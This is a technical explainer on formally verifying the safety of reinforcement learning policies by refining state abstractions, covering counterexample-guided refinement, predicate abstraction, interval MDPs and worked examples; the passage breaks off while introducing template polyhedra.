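# Refining state abstractions to verify the safety of reinforcement learning policies

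## What does a proof over groups of states establish?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, now usually a neural network, that maps the state of the surroundings, or an observation of that state, to an action or to a probability for each action. A high reward in training does not guarantee safe behaviour afterwards, so formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the finished policy is safe. When the states are continuous, verifiers commonly divide them into finitely many groups, or cells, and reason about each cell as a whole. If the cells are too coarse, the proof can fail even for a safe policy, and the verifier then refines the division by splitting some of them. The choice of which cells to split, and where, strongly affects whether the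 proof ever finishes.

### The closed loop and the safety property

Safety is a property of the closed loop formed by a policy and its environment, not of the policy alone. In this loop, each action produces the state that the policy acts on next. Bacci and Parker (2022) model the loop for policies that choose actions at random in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A state is a list of n real numbers, and some states count as failures. The environment is a fixed function that turns a state and an action into the next state. In every state, the policy gives each of finitely many actions a probability.

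The safety property can be strict or probabilistic. The strict form requires that no run from a permitted starting state ever enters a failure state. The probabilistic form, which Bacci and Parker check, requires that the probability of entering a failure state within k steps is at most p from every starting state. For a single starting state, this probability can be found with a finite calculation. It is 1 in a failure state, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the possible next states' failure probabilities with one fewer step remaining, weighted by how likely each next state is under the policy.

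The calculation can't be run for every starting state, because a continuous range contains infinitely many. Storing every variable as a 32-bit number makes the total finite but still too large to check. Two such variables have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take more than 580 years at a billion checks a second.

Simulation tests only a sample of cases, so it can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which engineers had compressed a rule table into 45 small neural networks. They simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft that were closing vertically, and only about seven ended in a near mid-air collision. The aircraft under the system's control flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven or so encounters, but a systematic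 search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

Many published proofs about policies concern a single decision rather than a whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that can go forward, left or right. A one-decision property is that the robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, under any sensor noise up to a fixed bound. A verifier can check this on the network without a model of the environment. A trajectory property is that no run from a given set of starting positions ever reaches a collision, and checking it requires a model of how the robot moves. These two kinds of check are also called open-loop and closed-loop verification.

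Proving that each individual decision satisfies a property does not prove that the whole trajectory is safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car already travelling too fast to stop. The car has not yet crashed, but no action now available can prevent a collision, and the decision that made it unavoidable came many steps earlier. Researchers had long tested the aircraft system's networks against properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran instead examined the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these generous assumptions, they found near collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's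 path when the system turned it back.

A trajectory verifier still uses the one-decision check as a component. At each step, it must bound what the network may do over a region of states, then feed that bound into a model of the environment.

### Cells, over-approximation and three verdicts

A cell is a group of concrete states that the verifier treats as one. The state abstraction is the finite model whose states are the cells, with an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first might move to some state in the second. The verifier must include an arrow for every move the real system can make, but it may also include arrows that match no real move. The resulting model is called an over-approximation because it includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly more.

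The rule makes the method sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. Every real run follows a path through the cells, so if no path from a starting cell reaches a cell containing a failure state, no real run fails. However, a path may reach such a cell even though no real run follows it. This is called a spurious counterexample, or false alarm.

A verifier can therefore end in three ways:

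- It proves the property.
- It finds a real violation: a run of the actual closed loop that fails or, for a probabilistic property, a set of failing runs whose total probability exceeds p.
- It stops undecided.

Some methods never report that a cell is unsafe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sorts cells only into guaranteed safe and inconclusive. Kresse and colleagues stress that a failed proof is not evidence of danger. No algorithm can avoid the undecided verdict in every case, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

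A proof also covers only the system that the verifier modelled. Bak and Tran did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Their proof applies to a version of the system that rounds the state before passing it to the networks, and they point out that the safety of this version does not imply the safety of the original. They also checked for collisions only once a second, when the system issues a command. Kresse and colleagues enclose the states between decisions as well, so their proofs also rule out brief unsafe states that a check once per step would miss.

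### A worked example on a line

Let the state be a number x between 0 and 10. Runs start in [0, 1), and every x from 8 upward is unsafe. The policy adds 1 when x is below 5 and subtracts 1 when x is 5 or more. The real system is safe because x climbs into [5, 6) and then alternates between [4, 5) and [5, 6) forever.

Suppose a verifier uses the cells [0, 4), [4, 8) and [8, 10]. For each cell, it lists every action that the policy takes anywhere in the cell, then applies each of those actions to the entire cell.

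| Cell | Actions found in the cell | Computed next states |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 4) | add 1 | [1, 5) |
| [4, 8) | add 1, subtract 1 | [5, 9) and [3, 7) |
| *After a split at 5:* | | |
| [4, 5) | add 1 | [5, 6) |
| [5, 8) | subtract 1 | [4, 7) |

The proof fails with three cells. The policy adds 1 at 4.5, so the abstraction allows that action everywhere in the middle cell, including at 7.5. Adding 1 to 7.5 gives 8.5, so the abstraction has a path from [0, 4) through [4, 8) to the unsafe cell. No real run follows this path, because the policy subtracts at 7.5.

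The error comes from bounding the actions separately from the states. A verifier that tracked which action goes with which state would compute [4, 7) as the next states of the middle cell and would not need to split it. This is easy on a line, but for neural networks, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Closing the Loop* that exact joint encodings of the network and dynamics do not scale to large networks. Verifiers therefore accept looser bounds and compensate by splitting cells.

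A single split at 5 fixes the example. Each safe cell now has only one action, and all the computed next states lie below 8. No run can leave the region formed by the cells [0, 4), [4, 5) and [5, 8), so the proof holds for any number of steps. It shows that x stays below 8, which is enough to establish safety, although x in fact never reaches 6.

Any cut from 5 to 7 completes the proof. A cut at 6 works, even though [4, 6) still contains both actions, because adding 1 to anything below 6 gives less than 7. A cut at 4.5 does not help, because [4.5, 8) still contains both actions and the path to 8.5 remains. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a stricter rule. It splits cells until each has one possible action or reaches a minimum size, on the grounds that a one-action cell adds no error to the description of the policy. After a cut at 6,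 this rule would also split [4, 6), which the proof does not require.

### Probabilities over a cell: the interval MDP

When the policy chooses at random, the transitions between cells need probabilities, and these differ between states in the same cell. The standard way to represent this is an interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP. A Markov decision process consists of states, the choices available in each, and a probability for every next state under every choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that an interval MDP replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound. An imagined adversary may then pick any values within the bounds that add up to 1.

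In a simple example, cell A contains safe states and cell F contains failure states. From A, the policy either brakes, which keeps the system in A, or accelerates, which sends it to F. The probability of accelerating ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 across the states in A. The interval MDP therefore has a transition from A to F with probability interval [0.01, 0.10] and one from A back to A with [0.90, 0.99].

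Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the worst case. It starts every transition at its lower bound, here 0.01 for F and 0.90 for A, which leaves 0.09 to distribute. For an upper bound on failure, it adds this remainder to the most dangerous next cell first, so F ends with 0.10 and A with 0.90. Over k steps, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9^k, or 0.19 for two steps and 0.271 for three. If the permitted level is 0.2, two steps are provably safe and three are undecided.

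The three-step figure assumes that the system is in the most dangerous part of A at every step, which may never happen. Suppose a split produces A1, where the policy accelerates with probability 0.01 to 0.02, and A2, where it accelerates with probability 0.02 to 0.10, and suppose that braking always leads into A1. The three-step bound is then 0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.98^2), or about 0.136, from A2 and about 0.059 from A1. Both are below 0.2, so the proof succeeds with the policy unchanged.

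Bacci and Parker prove the general result behind this calculation, which is that the highest failure probability computed for a cell in the interval MDP is at least as high as the true one for every state in that cell. They add that the corresponding lower figure is not always a true lower bound. One reason is that a cell counts as failing if any state in it fails. An upper bound above p therefore doesn't show whether the true failure probability is above p.

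In Bacci and Parker's construction, each choice in the interval MDP represents a part of the cell where the state might lie, not a decision by the policy, which is already fixed. The proof has to hold for every choice. When each cell has only one choice, as in the example above, the model is what *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls an interval Markov chain.

### Four things called uncertainty

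A reader cannot tell from an interval such as [0.01, 0.10] what caused its width, and the literature uses "uncertainty" for at least four different things.

One source of uncertainty is the policy's own randomness. In a particular state, the network may accelerate with probability exactly 0.05. We can read that probability off the network, but the next action is still random. Suilen and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it is inherent in the system and more data cannot reduce it. Dividing the state space into smaller cells cannot reduce it either.

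The slack from grouping states is an artefact of the verifier. In the example, the interval [0.01, 0.10] was wide because A grouped states in which the policy behaves differently, not because of chance. Splitting A can reduce this slack directly.

Unknown environment dynamics are a separate source of uncertainty. Bacci and Parker assume a known environment with no randomness of its own. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a simulator and a limit on how quickly outcomes can diverge as starting states move apart. It constructs a policy rather than checking one already trained, but it also uses an interval MDP, whose intervals must cover both the statistical error of a finite sample and the error from dividing up the state space. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only with a confidence that the user sets in advance, leaving a small chance that an unlucky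 sample has produced a false bound. Using finer cells does not make up for having too little data. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that ordinary Markov decision processes model chance adequately but do not account robustly for this lack of knowledge about the dynamics.

Perception error arises when the policy acts on a camera image instead of the state itself. No formula describes what a camera will record, so the proof uses a perception surrogate, a model that maps a physical state to an image or a set of images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that their guarantees hold for the system with the surrogate, and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. Splitting cells more finely does not reduce the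 mismatch between the surrogate and the camera.

### Mixed cells and loose cells

A cell may be undecided for two reasons. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no single verdict fits it. A loose cell has one correct verdict for all its states, but the verifier's bounds are too wide to prove it. On the line, [4, 8) was loose because every run that starts there is safe but the verifier could not prove it. A cell [7, 9) would be mixed, since 7.5 is a safe starting point and 8.5 is not.

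A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe states, so better bounds cannot settle it as a whole, and it has to be split. Splitting may never separate the states completely. If the border between safe and unsafe states is curved and the cells are boxes, some boxes will always straddle it, however small they become. For a loose cell, either a split or a tighter calculation over the same cell may be enough.

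In the emergency-braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, the state is a car's distance from an obstacle and its speed, divided into 10,000 cells, with a surrogate in place of the camera. The best earlier verifier left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure proved 3,867 of them safe and found a real violation, within the surrogate system, in the remaining one. Almost all of the undecided cells were therefore safe, but the earlier analysis was too loose to prove it. By their breakdown, 2,208 of the 3,867 needed only a forward calculation with no refinement, and an analysis that works backward from the unsafe states proved another 1,105, so most of the proofs did not depend on splitting cells. Mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe states, are harder to count in these results. The procedure marks a cell as falsified once it confirms one unsafe run from it, even if other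 states in the cell are safe, so the 3,464 falsified cells may include many mixed ones.

Rules for choosing the next split differ in which uncertainty they measure. A rule driven by counterexamples responds only to grouping slack that has already produced a false alarm. The probability spread is the largest difference, across actions, between the highest and lowest probability that the policy may give an action within a cell. It measures how much the policy varies there, whether or not that variation affects safety. The bound gap, the difference between the upper and lower bounds on a cell's probability of failure, relates more directly to the safety verdict, but it combines the policy's variation with slack in the dynamics and, where the intervals come from samples, statistical error. The width of a reachable set, the computed set of states that the closed loop may occupy at a given step,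 reflects everything that has widened the set up to that step, including real differences between runs. None of these quantities reflects a mismatch between a camera and its surrogate, because the mismatch lies outside the model.

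## How does a false alarm show where to split?

A counterexample in the abstraction is a path of cells with an action for each move between them. If no real run follows that path, at least one cell on it must group states that should be separate. A verifier can look for such a cell, split it and try again, so it adds detail only where a coarse grouping has blocked a proof.

### The refinement loop

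Clarke and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2000 and published a fuller account in 2003. The method's name is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR. It repeats four steps:

1. Build the abstraction from the current cells.
2. Search it for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one. If there is none, the system is safe and the loop ends.
3. Test whether a real run follows the path. If one does, the system is unsafe and the loop ends.
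4. If none does, split cells to rule the path out, then return to step 1.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces such loops back to early software verification. Researchers first developed them for purely discrete systems and later extended them to timed automata (finite machines with clocks) and hybrid systems (which mix continuous motion with discrete switching).

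In all of these systems, fairly short formulas describe what can happen next. With a learned policy, the next action comes from a neural network, so step 3 must also establish what the network would do at every point along the path. After a failed check, the policy can also be trained further, but in the work below the policy stays fixed and only the cells change.

### Cells made from predicates

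Graf and Saïdi introduced predicate abstraction in 1997. The verifier keeps a list of predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on the state variables, such as x ≥ 3 or x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same predicates form one cell, so k predicates make at most 2^k cells. To refine the abstraction, the verifier adds a predicate, which splits every cell that its boundary crosses, including cells that were not involved in the false alarm.

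Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) adapted the technique to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* and called the result policy predicate abstraction. In their setting, a state is a list of bounded integers. The network scores every action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring one. Each action has a guard, a condition that must hold before the action is possible, and an update, a linear formula for the new values. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

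To decide whether an arrow joins two cells, the verifier calls a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves none exist. Vinzent and colleagues give an example with two variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. An action is possible when x ≥ y, and it lowers x by 1. An arrow leads from the cell x ≥ y to the cell x < y if some state satisfies both x ≥ y and x − 1 < y. The state x = y = 1 does, so without a policy the arrow belongs in the model. For a policy, the verifier adds constraints that describe every neuron and require this action to score higher than the others. The arrow then stays only if some state meets all the constraints.

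This joint test of state and action would have made the split at 5 unnecessary in the earlier example on a line.

The test takes a lot of computation because the network's neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore gives the solver two cases to consider. Vinzent and colleagues reduce the computation by first treating the integers as real numbers, which lets them use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. If the solution contains a fraction such as x = 2.4, they search separately under x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3.

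Each of these queries covers one decision and contains one copy of the network. The main alternative, bounded model checking, encodes a whole run of n steps as a single query with n copies of the network, which quickly becomes too large to solve as n grows.

In the 2022 work, people wrote the predicates by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many they supplied. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) report that verification is fastest with an intermediate number, because with too few predicates each query covers a large region of network inputs and takes a long time, while too many produce a very large number of cells. They used the CEGAR loop to find suitable predicates automatically.

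### Paths that the dynamics or the policy rule out

An arrow between two cells shows only that at least one state in the first cell can make the move. Vinzent and colleagues call such a state a witness. The arrows along a path through several cells may have unrelated witnesses, so one move may end in a different state from the one where the next move starts. This is why false alarms remain even with the joint test.

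Such a path can be spurious because of the dynamics, meaning that no run from a permitted starting state can take the path's sequence of actions and end in an unsafe state under any policy. It can also be spurious because of the policy, if the environment allows such a run but the network would select a different action at some state along it.

The 2023 algorithm tests the dynamics first because that query leaves out the network and takes little compute. If a run is possible under the dynamics, the solver returns one, and the algorithm evaluates the network on each state in that run to check whether the policy would follow it.

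The algorithm uses weakest preconditions to repair an error in the dynamics. The weakest precondition of a condition under an action is what must hold before the action for the condition to hold afterwards. Substitution gives this precondition. If an action changes d to d − 3, then d ≤ 2 holds afterwards exactly when d − 3 ≤ 2 beforehand, that is, when d ≤ 5. For two such actions in a row, the precondition is d ≤ 8. Adding these conditions as predicates lets the abstraction track, from the first step, whether the sequence of actions can end with d ≤ 2.

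The paper offers two ways to repair an error caused by the policy. Both begin with the state s on the solver's run at which the network departs from the path:

- **Witness splitting** compares s with the witness w, a state in the same cell where the network does choose the required action. For each variable whose value differs between them, it adds a cut at w's value, with s on the other side.
- **Concretization exclusion** ignores w and isolates s from every other state. For each variable v that has the value c in s, it adds the predicates v ≤ c − 1 and v ≥ c + 1.

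In both cases, the algorithm then carries the new predicates back to the earlier steps of the path by taking weakest preconditions.

### A worked example: a robot near a wall

Suppose a delivery robot is at distance d from a wall, where d is a whole number from 0 to 8, and its job has an urgency u from 0 to 9 that never changes. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or advance, which lowers d by 3 and is possible only when d is at least 3. The policy advances when d + u is at least 10 and otherwise waits. Runs start at d = 8 with u at most 4, and distances of 2 or less are unsafe.

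The policy is safe because the robot advances at most once, to d = 5, where d + u is at most 9 and the policy waits. The verifier starts with no predicates, so all 90 states are in one cell. The table shows one possible run of the loop with witness splitting, with states written as (d, u).

| Round | False alarm | Why no real run matches | Predicates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only cell contains both starting and unsafe states | No state is both | d ≤ 2 |
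| 2 | Advance once | One advance from d = 8 reaches only d = 5 | d ≤ 5 |
| 3 | Advance twice | The policy waits at (5, 2); the witness was (4, 7) | d > 4, u < 7, d > 7 |
| 4 | Advance twice | The policy waits at (5, 2); the witness was (5, 6) | u < 6 |
| 5 | Advance twice | The policy waits at (5, 2); the witness was (5, 5) | u < 5 |

In round 3, the dynamics allow a run from (8, 2) through (5, 2) to the unsafe state (2, 2). The policy advances at (8, 2), where the sum is exactly 10, but waits at (5, 2). The abstraction included a second advance only because (5, 2) shared a cell with (4, 7), where the policy does advance. Since (5, 2) has a larger d and a smaller u than this witness, the possible cuts are d > 4 and u < 7. The first advance lowers d by 3, so carrying d > 4 back through it gives d > 7.

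After round 5, every run starts in the cell with d = 8 and u ≤ 4. Advancing leads to the cell with d = 5 and u ≤ 4, where the policy always waits, so the proof is complete. The seven predicates define 20 cells, but only these two are reachable from the start under the policy, so the verifier does not need to explore the rest.

Rounds 4 and 5 were necessary because the algorithm made each cut at the witness, short of the place where the policy changes its action. If the solver had returned (5, 5) as the witness in round 3, the algorithm would have added u < 5 immediately, and the proof would have needed three predicates instead of seven. The false alarm identified the right cell with either witness, but the position of the cut depended on which of several valid witnesses the solver returned.

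Concretization exclusion also depends on which runs the solver returns. In round 3, it would isolate (5, 2) by adding d ≤ 4, d ≥ 6, u ≤ 1 and u ≥ 3. The alarm would remain, because runs that start with u = 3 or u = 4 would still share a cell with much more urgent jobs. The method would need three rounds to deal with the policy if the solver's later runs passed through (5, 3) and then (5, 4), but only one if its first run passed through (5, 4).

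### Why the loop ends

Vinzent and colleagues prove that every round separates at least two states that previously shared a cell. Bounded integers allow only finitely many states, so the loop must end. The robot has 90 states and starts with one cell, so the loop can run for at most 89 rounds. In the extreme case, every cell holds a single state and the abstraction matches the real system exactly.

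The guarantee holds even though the algorithm examines only one concrete run per round and might miss a real violation that takes the same actions from a different starting state. Checking for such violations would need a query with a copy of the network for every step, which the method is designed to avoid. Skipping this check is sound because the abstraction includes every real run, however finely the verifier splits it. A missed violation therefore keeps producing alarms until the solver returns a run that the policy really follows.

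For problems of realistic size, the guarantee gives no useful limit on running time, because there are far too many states for the loop to separate them all. Whether the loop finishes in practice depends on how soon it finds a few good predicates.

### What the loop proved about planning policies

The 2023 experiments used three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, a policy moves blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In a sliding-tile puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

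Across 27 combinations of problem and policy, witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in 6 and left 7 undecided. The Blocksworld times show how quickly the difficulty grows. Some of these policies receive the cost of each move as an extra input, which adds state variables.

| Problem | 16 units per layer | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no costs | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
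| 6 blocks, no costs | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks, no costs | 29,156 s | undecided | undecided |
| 4 blocks, with costs | 370 s | 604 s | 25,081 s |
| 6 blocks, with costs | 2,413 s | 1,323 s | undecided |

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe. nuXmv did better at finding violations. On three of the six unsafe policies it was 10 to 100 times faster than the new tool, although on Transport the new tool was about 100 times faster than nuXmv's best algorithm. Because nuXmv was not designed for neural networks, these results do not show how the method compares with verifiers that were designed for them.

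Two of the 14 proofs also concern policies of little practical use. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) left the sliding-tile puzzle out of its own tests because the neural policies for that puzzle never reached the goal.

The order in which the tool searched for false alarms greatly affected its performance. The loop can stop building an abstraction as soon as it finds one unsafe path, so the tool first expands the cells closest to the unsafe condition. It measures closeness by counting the predicates whose values differ from those the condition implies, with fewer differences meaning closer. Without this ordering, witness splitting solved seven fewer problems. On one eight-block problem, the ordering cut the time from 28,757 seconds to 169.

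Vinzent and colleagues put the method's practical limit at around 80 predicates, though the two sliding-tile proofs used 123 and 128. The seven undecided runs ended with 14 to 86 predicates, and the low counts reflect slow progress. In most problems, most rounds dealt with the dynamics rather than the policy. In the eight-block proof, only seven of the 32 rounds dealt with a decision by the network. Transport was the exception, with 20 of 22 rounds dealing with the policy in one case.

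Witness splitting solved three more problems than concretization exclusion. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 of the other problems, mainly easy ones. It isolates states one at a time, which works when there are few to isolate.

### Where inside the cell should the cut go?

In the robot example, the cut d > 4 was unnecessary. Starting from the witness (4, 7), changing d to 5 does not change the policy's action, but lowering u to 2 does, so only u matters for telling the two states apart. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether identifying such variables would make the loop faster.

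One method moves the witness's variables part of the way towards the other state and uses a solver to check whether the network's action could change. It looks for the smallest movement that can change the action, then cuts only on the variables it cannot discard as irrelevant. Its evaluation compared three positions for the cut: at the witness, halfway between the two states, and at the estimated point where the action changes. The baseline chose variables and positions at random.

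No method was consistently best. The researchers ran each one with 10 random seeds on 18 problems, and at least one method succeeded on 16 of them. On nine problems, every method, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. Cutting at the witness did somewhat better overall than cutting at the other two positions. For each method, the times on at least half of the solved problems varied between seeds by about as much as their average.

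The careful choice of variables did change which predicates the loop added. On one eight-block problem, the loop added 11 predicates for policy errors instead of 27, but it added more for the dynamics, so the total stayed at 62. The number of rounds rose from 36 to 52. Vinzent and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that their benchmarks are too small to show the differences. The evidence so far supports using a false alarm to choose the cell, but it does not show that any rule for placing the cut clearly beats chance.

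### When one path is not enough

If a safety property limits the probability of failure to 0.2, a single failing path with probability 0.15 does not violate it. A counterexample must therefore contain enough failing behaviour for its total probability to exceed 0.2, and researchers have disagreed about what form it should take.

In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) examined three proposed forms of counterexample: a collection of runs, a tree-shaped model, and a Markov chain, which is a probabilistic model with no choices left open. They showed that each is too limited for the broad class of safety properties they wanted to check. They instead used small Markov decision processes taken from the abstract model. Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general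 algorithm for it, but a fast algorithm can find one that would no longer show the violation if any part were removed.

Also in 2008, Hermanns and colleagues developed a loop that analyses a counterexample through its paths. They assume the worst possible choices in the abstraction and collect failing paths, most probable first, until the paths' total probability exceeds the limit. If the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit, finitely many paths are enough to show it.

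*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this approach to neural policies. It covers policies that always take the same action in the same state, in random environments and with no limit on the number of steps, whereas Bacci and Parker studied random policies in a predictable environment over a fixed number of steps. Where the environment also has outcomes without known probabilities, the verifier assumes the worst case.

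The collected paths must also share a starting state, so checking them one by one is not enough. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and one starting cell contains the states x = 2 and x = 6. Two failing paths each have probability 0.15, but one is possible only from x = 2 and the other only from x = 6. The abstraction adds their probabilities to get 0.30 and reports a violation, although a real run starts in just one of these states, from which only one of the paths is possible.

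Before dismissing the alarm, the verifier must account for failing paths it has not yet collected. If the abstract counterexample has a total probability of 0.33, the remaining paths can add at most 0.03 to the 0.15, which gives at most 0.18, so the alarm is false. If the total is 0.40, the result could be as high as 0.25, so the verifier has to collect more paths. Once it establishes that the alarm is false, it adds the predicate x ≤ 2, which puts the two starting states in different cells.

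A probabilistic alarm can therefore be false in four ways.

| | Because of the dynamics | Because of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One path | No possible run from a starting state follows it | Possible runs follow it, but the network would leave every one of them |
| The set of paths | No single starting state makes enough of them possible | Each path is possible under the network, but no single starting state gives enough of them |

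For a single path, the algorithm uses the repairs described above, with weakest preconditions for the dynamics and witness splitting for the policy. For a set of paths, it finds starting states from which different paths are possible, then adds cuts between those states. It checks all the errors in the dynamics before it checks the network.

The last of the four checks is difficult because an exact answer would require solving an optimisation problem that includes the network. The algorithm uses a stricter test instead. It selects the most probable subset of paths that the dynamics allow from one starting state, then checks whether the network would allow that whole subset from a shared starting state. If it would not, a different subset may still give a real violation, in which case the split is unnecessary. The loop still ends with a correct verdict because, as before, there are finitely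 many states to separate.

### How tight were the probability bounds?

The algorithm can check one fixed limit on the worst-case probability of failure, or vary the limit to find lower and upper bounds on that probability. In the 2026 experiments, the goal was to bring the two bounds within 0.05 of each other, again within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. The benchmarks were new versions of the same planning problems, with random events that directly threaten safety, such as a block falling onto the table.

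It completed the analysis on 16 of 32 instances. The examples below are policies without move costs or a filter on their actions.

| Problem | Units per layer | Bounds on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |

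The count of 16 completed analyses overstates how well the method proved safety. In 10 of them, the lower bound was at least 0.95 and the upper bound was still 1, its value before any analysis. These results usefully show that a policy is very likely to fail in the worst case, but they did not require proving that failures are rare. The algorithm brought the upper bound below 1 on only nine of the 32 instances, including three that it did not finish. All nine were Blocksworld problems with four or six blocks, and the lowest upper bound was 0.19. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method could prove the very small failure probabilities that a safety-critical system would need.

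Analysing the counterexamples was often the bottleneck. On eight instances, the set of failing paths grew beyond 10,000, and six of those runs hit the time or memory limit. Policies with a filter that excludes impossible actions were especially hard, and nine of the 13 instances with one did not finish. The filter tends to produce counterexamples with very many improbable paths.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. Only Storm solved anything, finishing one six-block instance in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. None of these tools accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers had to encode each network as an ordinary automaton, in some cases with rounded values. As with nuXmv, the comparison shows that general tools perform poorly on neural policies, but not how a specialised competitor would perform.

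### Known dynamics, whole numbers and small networks

All of these proofs assume that the verifier has an exact description of the environment. If the description is wrong, the loop cannot detect the error, because it tests every alarm against that same description. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully model the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

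The neural experiments also used bounded integers, linear updates, a small set of actions and ReLU networks with at most 128 hidden units. The loop does not depend on the network, since it needs only a solver that can decide whether an arrow exists. Jain and colleagues replaced the networks with tree ensembles, which add up the scores from many decision trees. They trained the ensembles to imitate the neural policies and used a solver built for tree ensembles. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

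When the states are whole numbers, it may be better to avoid false alarms entirely. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) store exact sets of states in decision diagrams, a compact data structure for true-or-false functions, and follow the policy forward from the starting states. Because the sets are not over-approximated, they need no refinement. On 30 tree-ensemble problems, the best single version of this method settled 27, while policy predicate abstraction settled 26. The new method was much faster on the larger problems, taking 12 seconds on one six-block problem where predicate abstraction took 2,118.

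This method represents each variable with a fixed number of bits, so it does not carry over directly to continuous states. Predicate abstraction can handle continuous states because a finite set of predicates defines finitely many cells. Jain and colleagues applied it to a wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, whose state consists of real-valued distance readings and whose actions are turning left, turning right and moving forward. Earlier work on the same robot had checked only whether a single decision would drive it into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues extended the check to a trajectory, testing whether the robot would ever hit a wall that starts several steps away.

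With continuous states, the loop is no longer guaranteed to end, because the verifier can always separate two more states. Suppose the urgency u in the robot example could be any real number from 0 to 9. At d = 5, the policy advances whenever u is at least 5. Cuts at successive witnesses might fall at 7, 6, 5.5, 5.25 and so on, and each would leave the states between 5 and the cut in the same cell as the safe ones. The proof would succeed only if the solver happened to return exactly 5. A cut halfway between (5, 2) and a witness at u = 7 would fall at 4.5 and finish the proof at once, although halfway cuts did slightly worse in the integer experiments. For the probabilistic version of the loop, Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous state variables to future work.

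## How does splitting by the policy's action probabilities work?

Bacci and Parker's method handles continuous states and splits a cell whenever the policy's action probabilities vary too much within it, without waiting for a false alarm. The method assumes that the policy chooses actions at random. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists several reasons for using such policies. Opponents find them harder to predict, they can work better when the sensors show only part of the state, and they keep exploring if training continues after deployment.

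### Cells with a fixed set of directions

Each cell is a template polyhedron, a convex shape whose faces can point only in directions chosen beforehand. If the directions are δ₁ to δₘ, the cell is the set of states s where δᵢ · s ≤ dᵢ for all i. Each number dᵢ sets how far the cell extends in direction δᵢ. With two variables, x and y, the directions x, −x, y and −y produce rectangles. Adding x + y, x − y and their opposites produces octagons.

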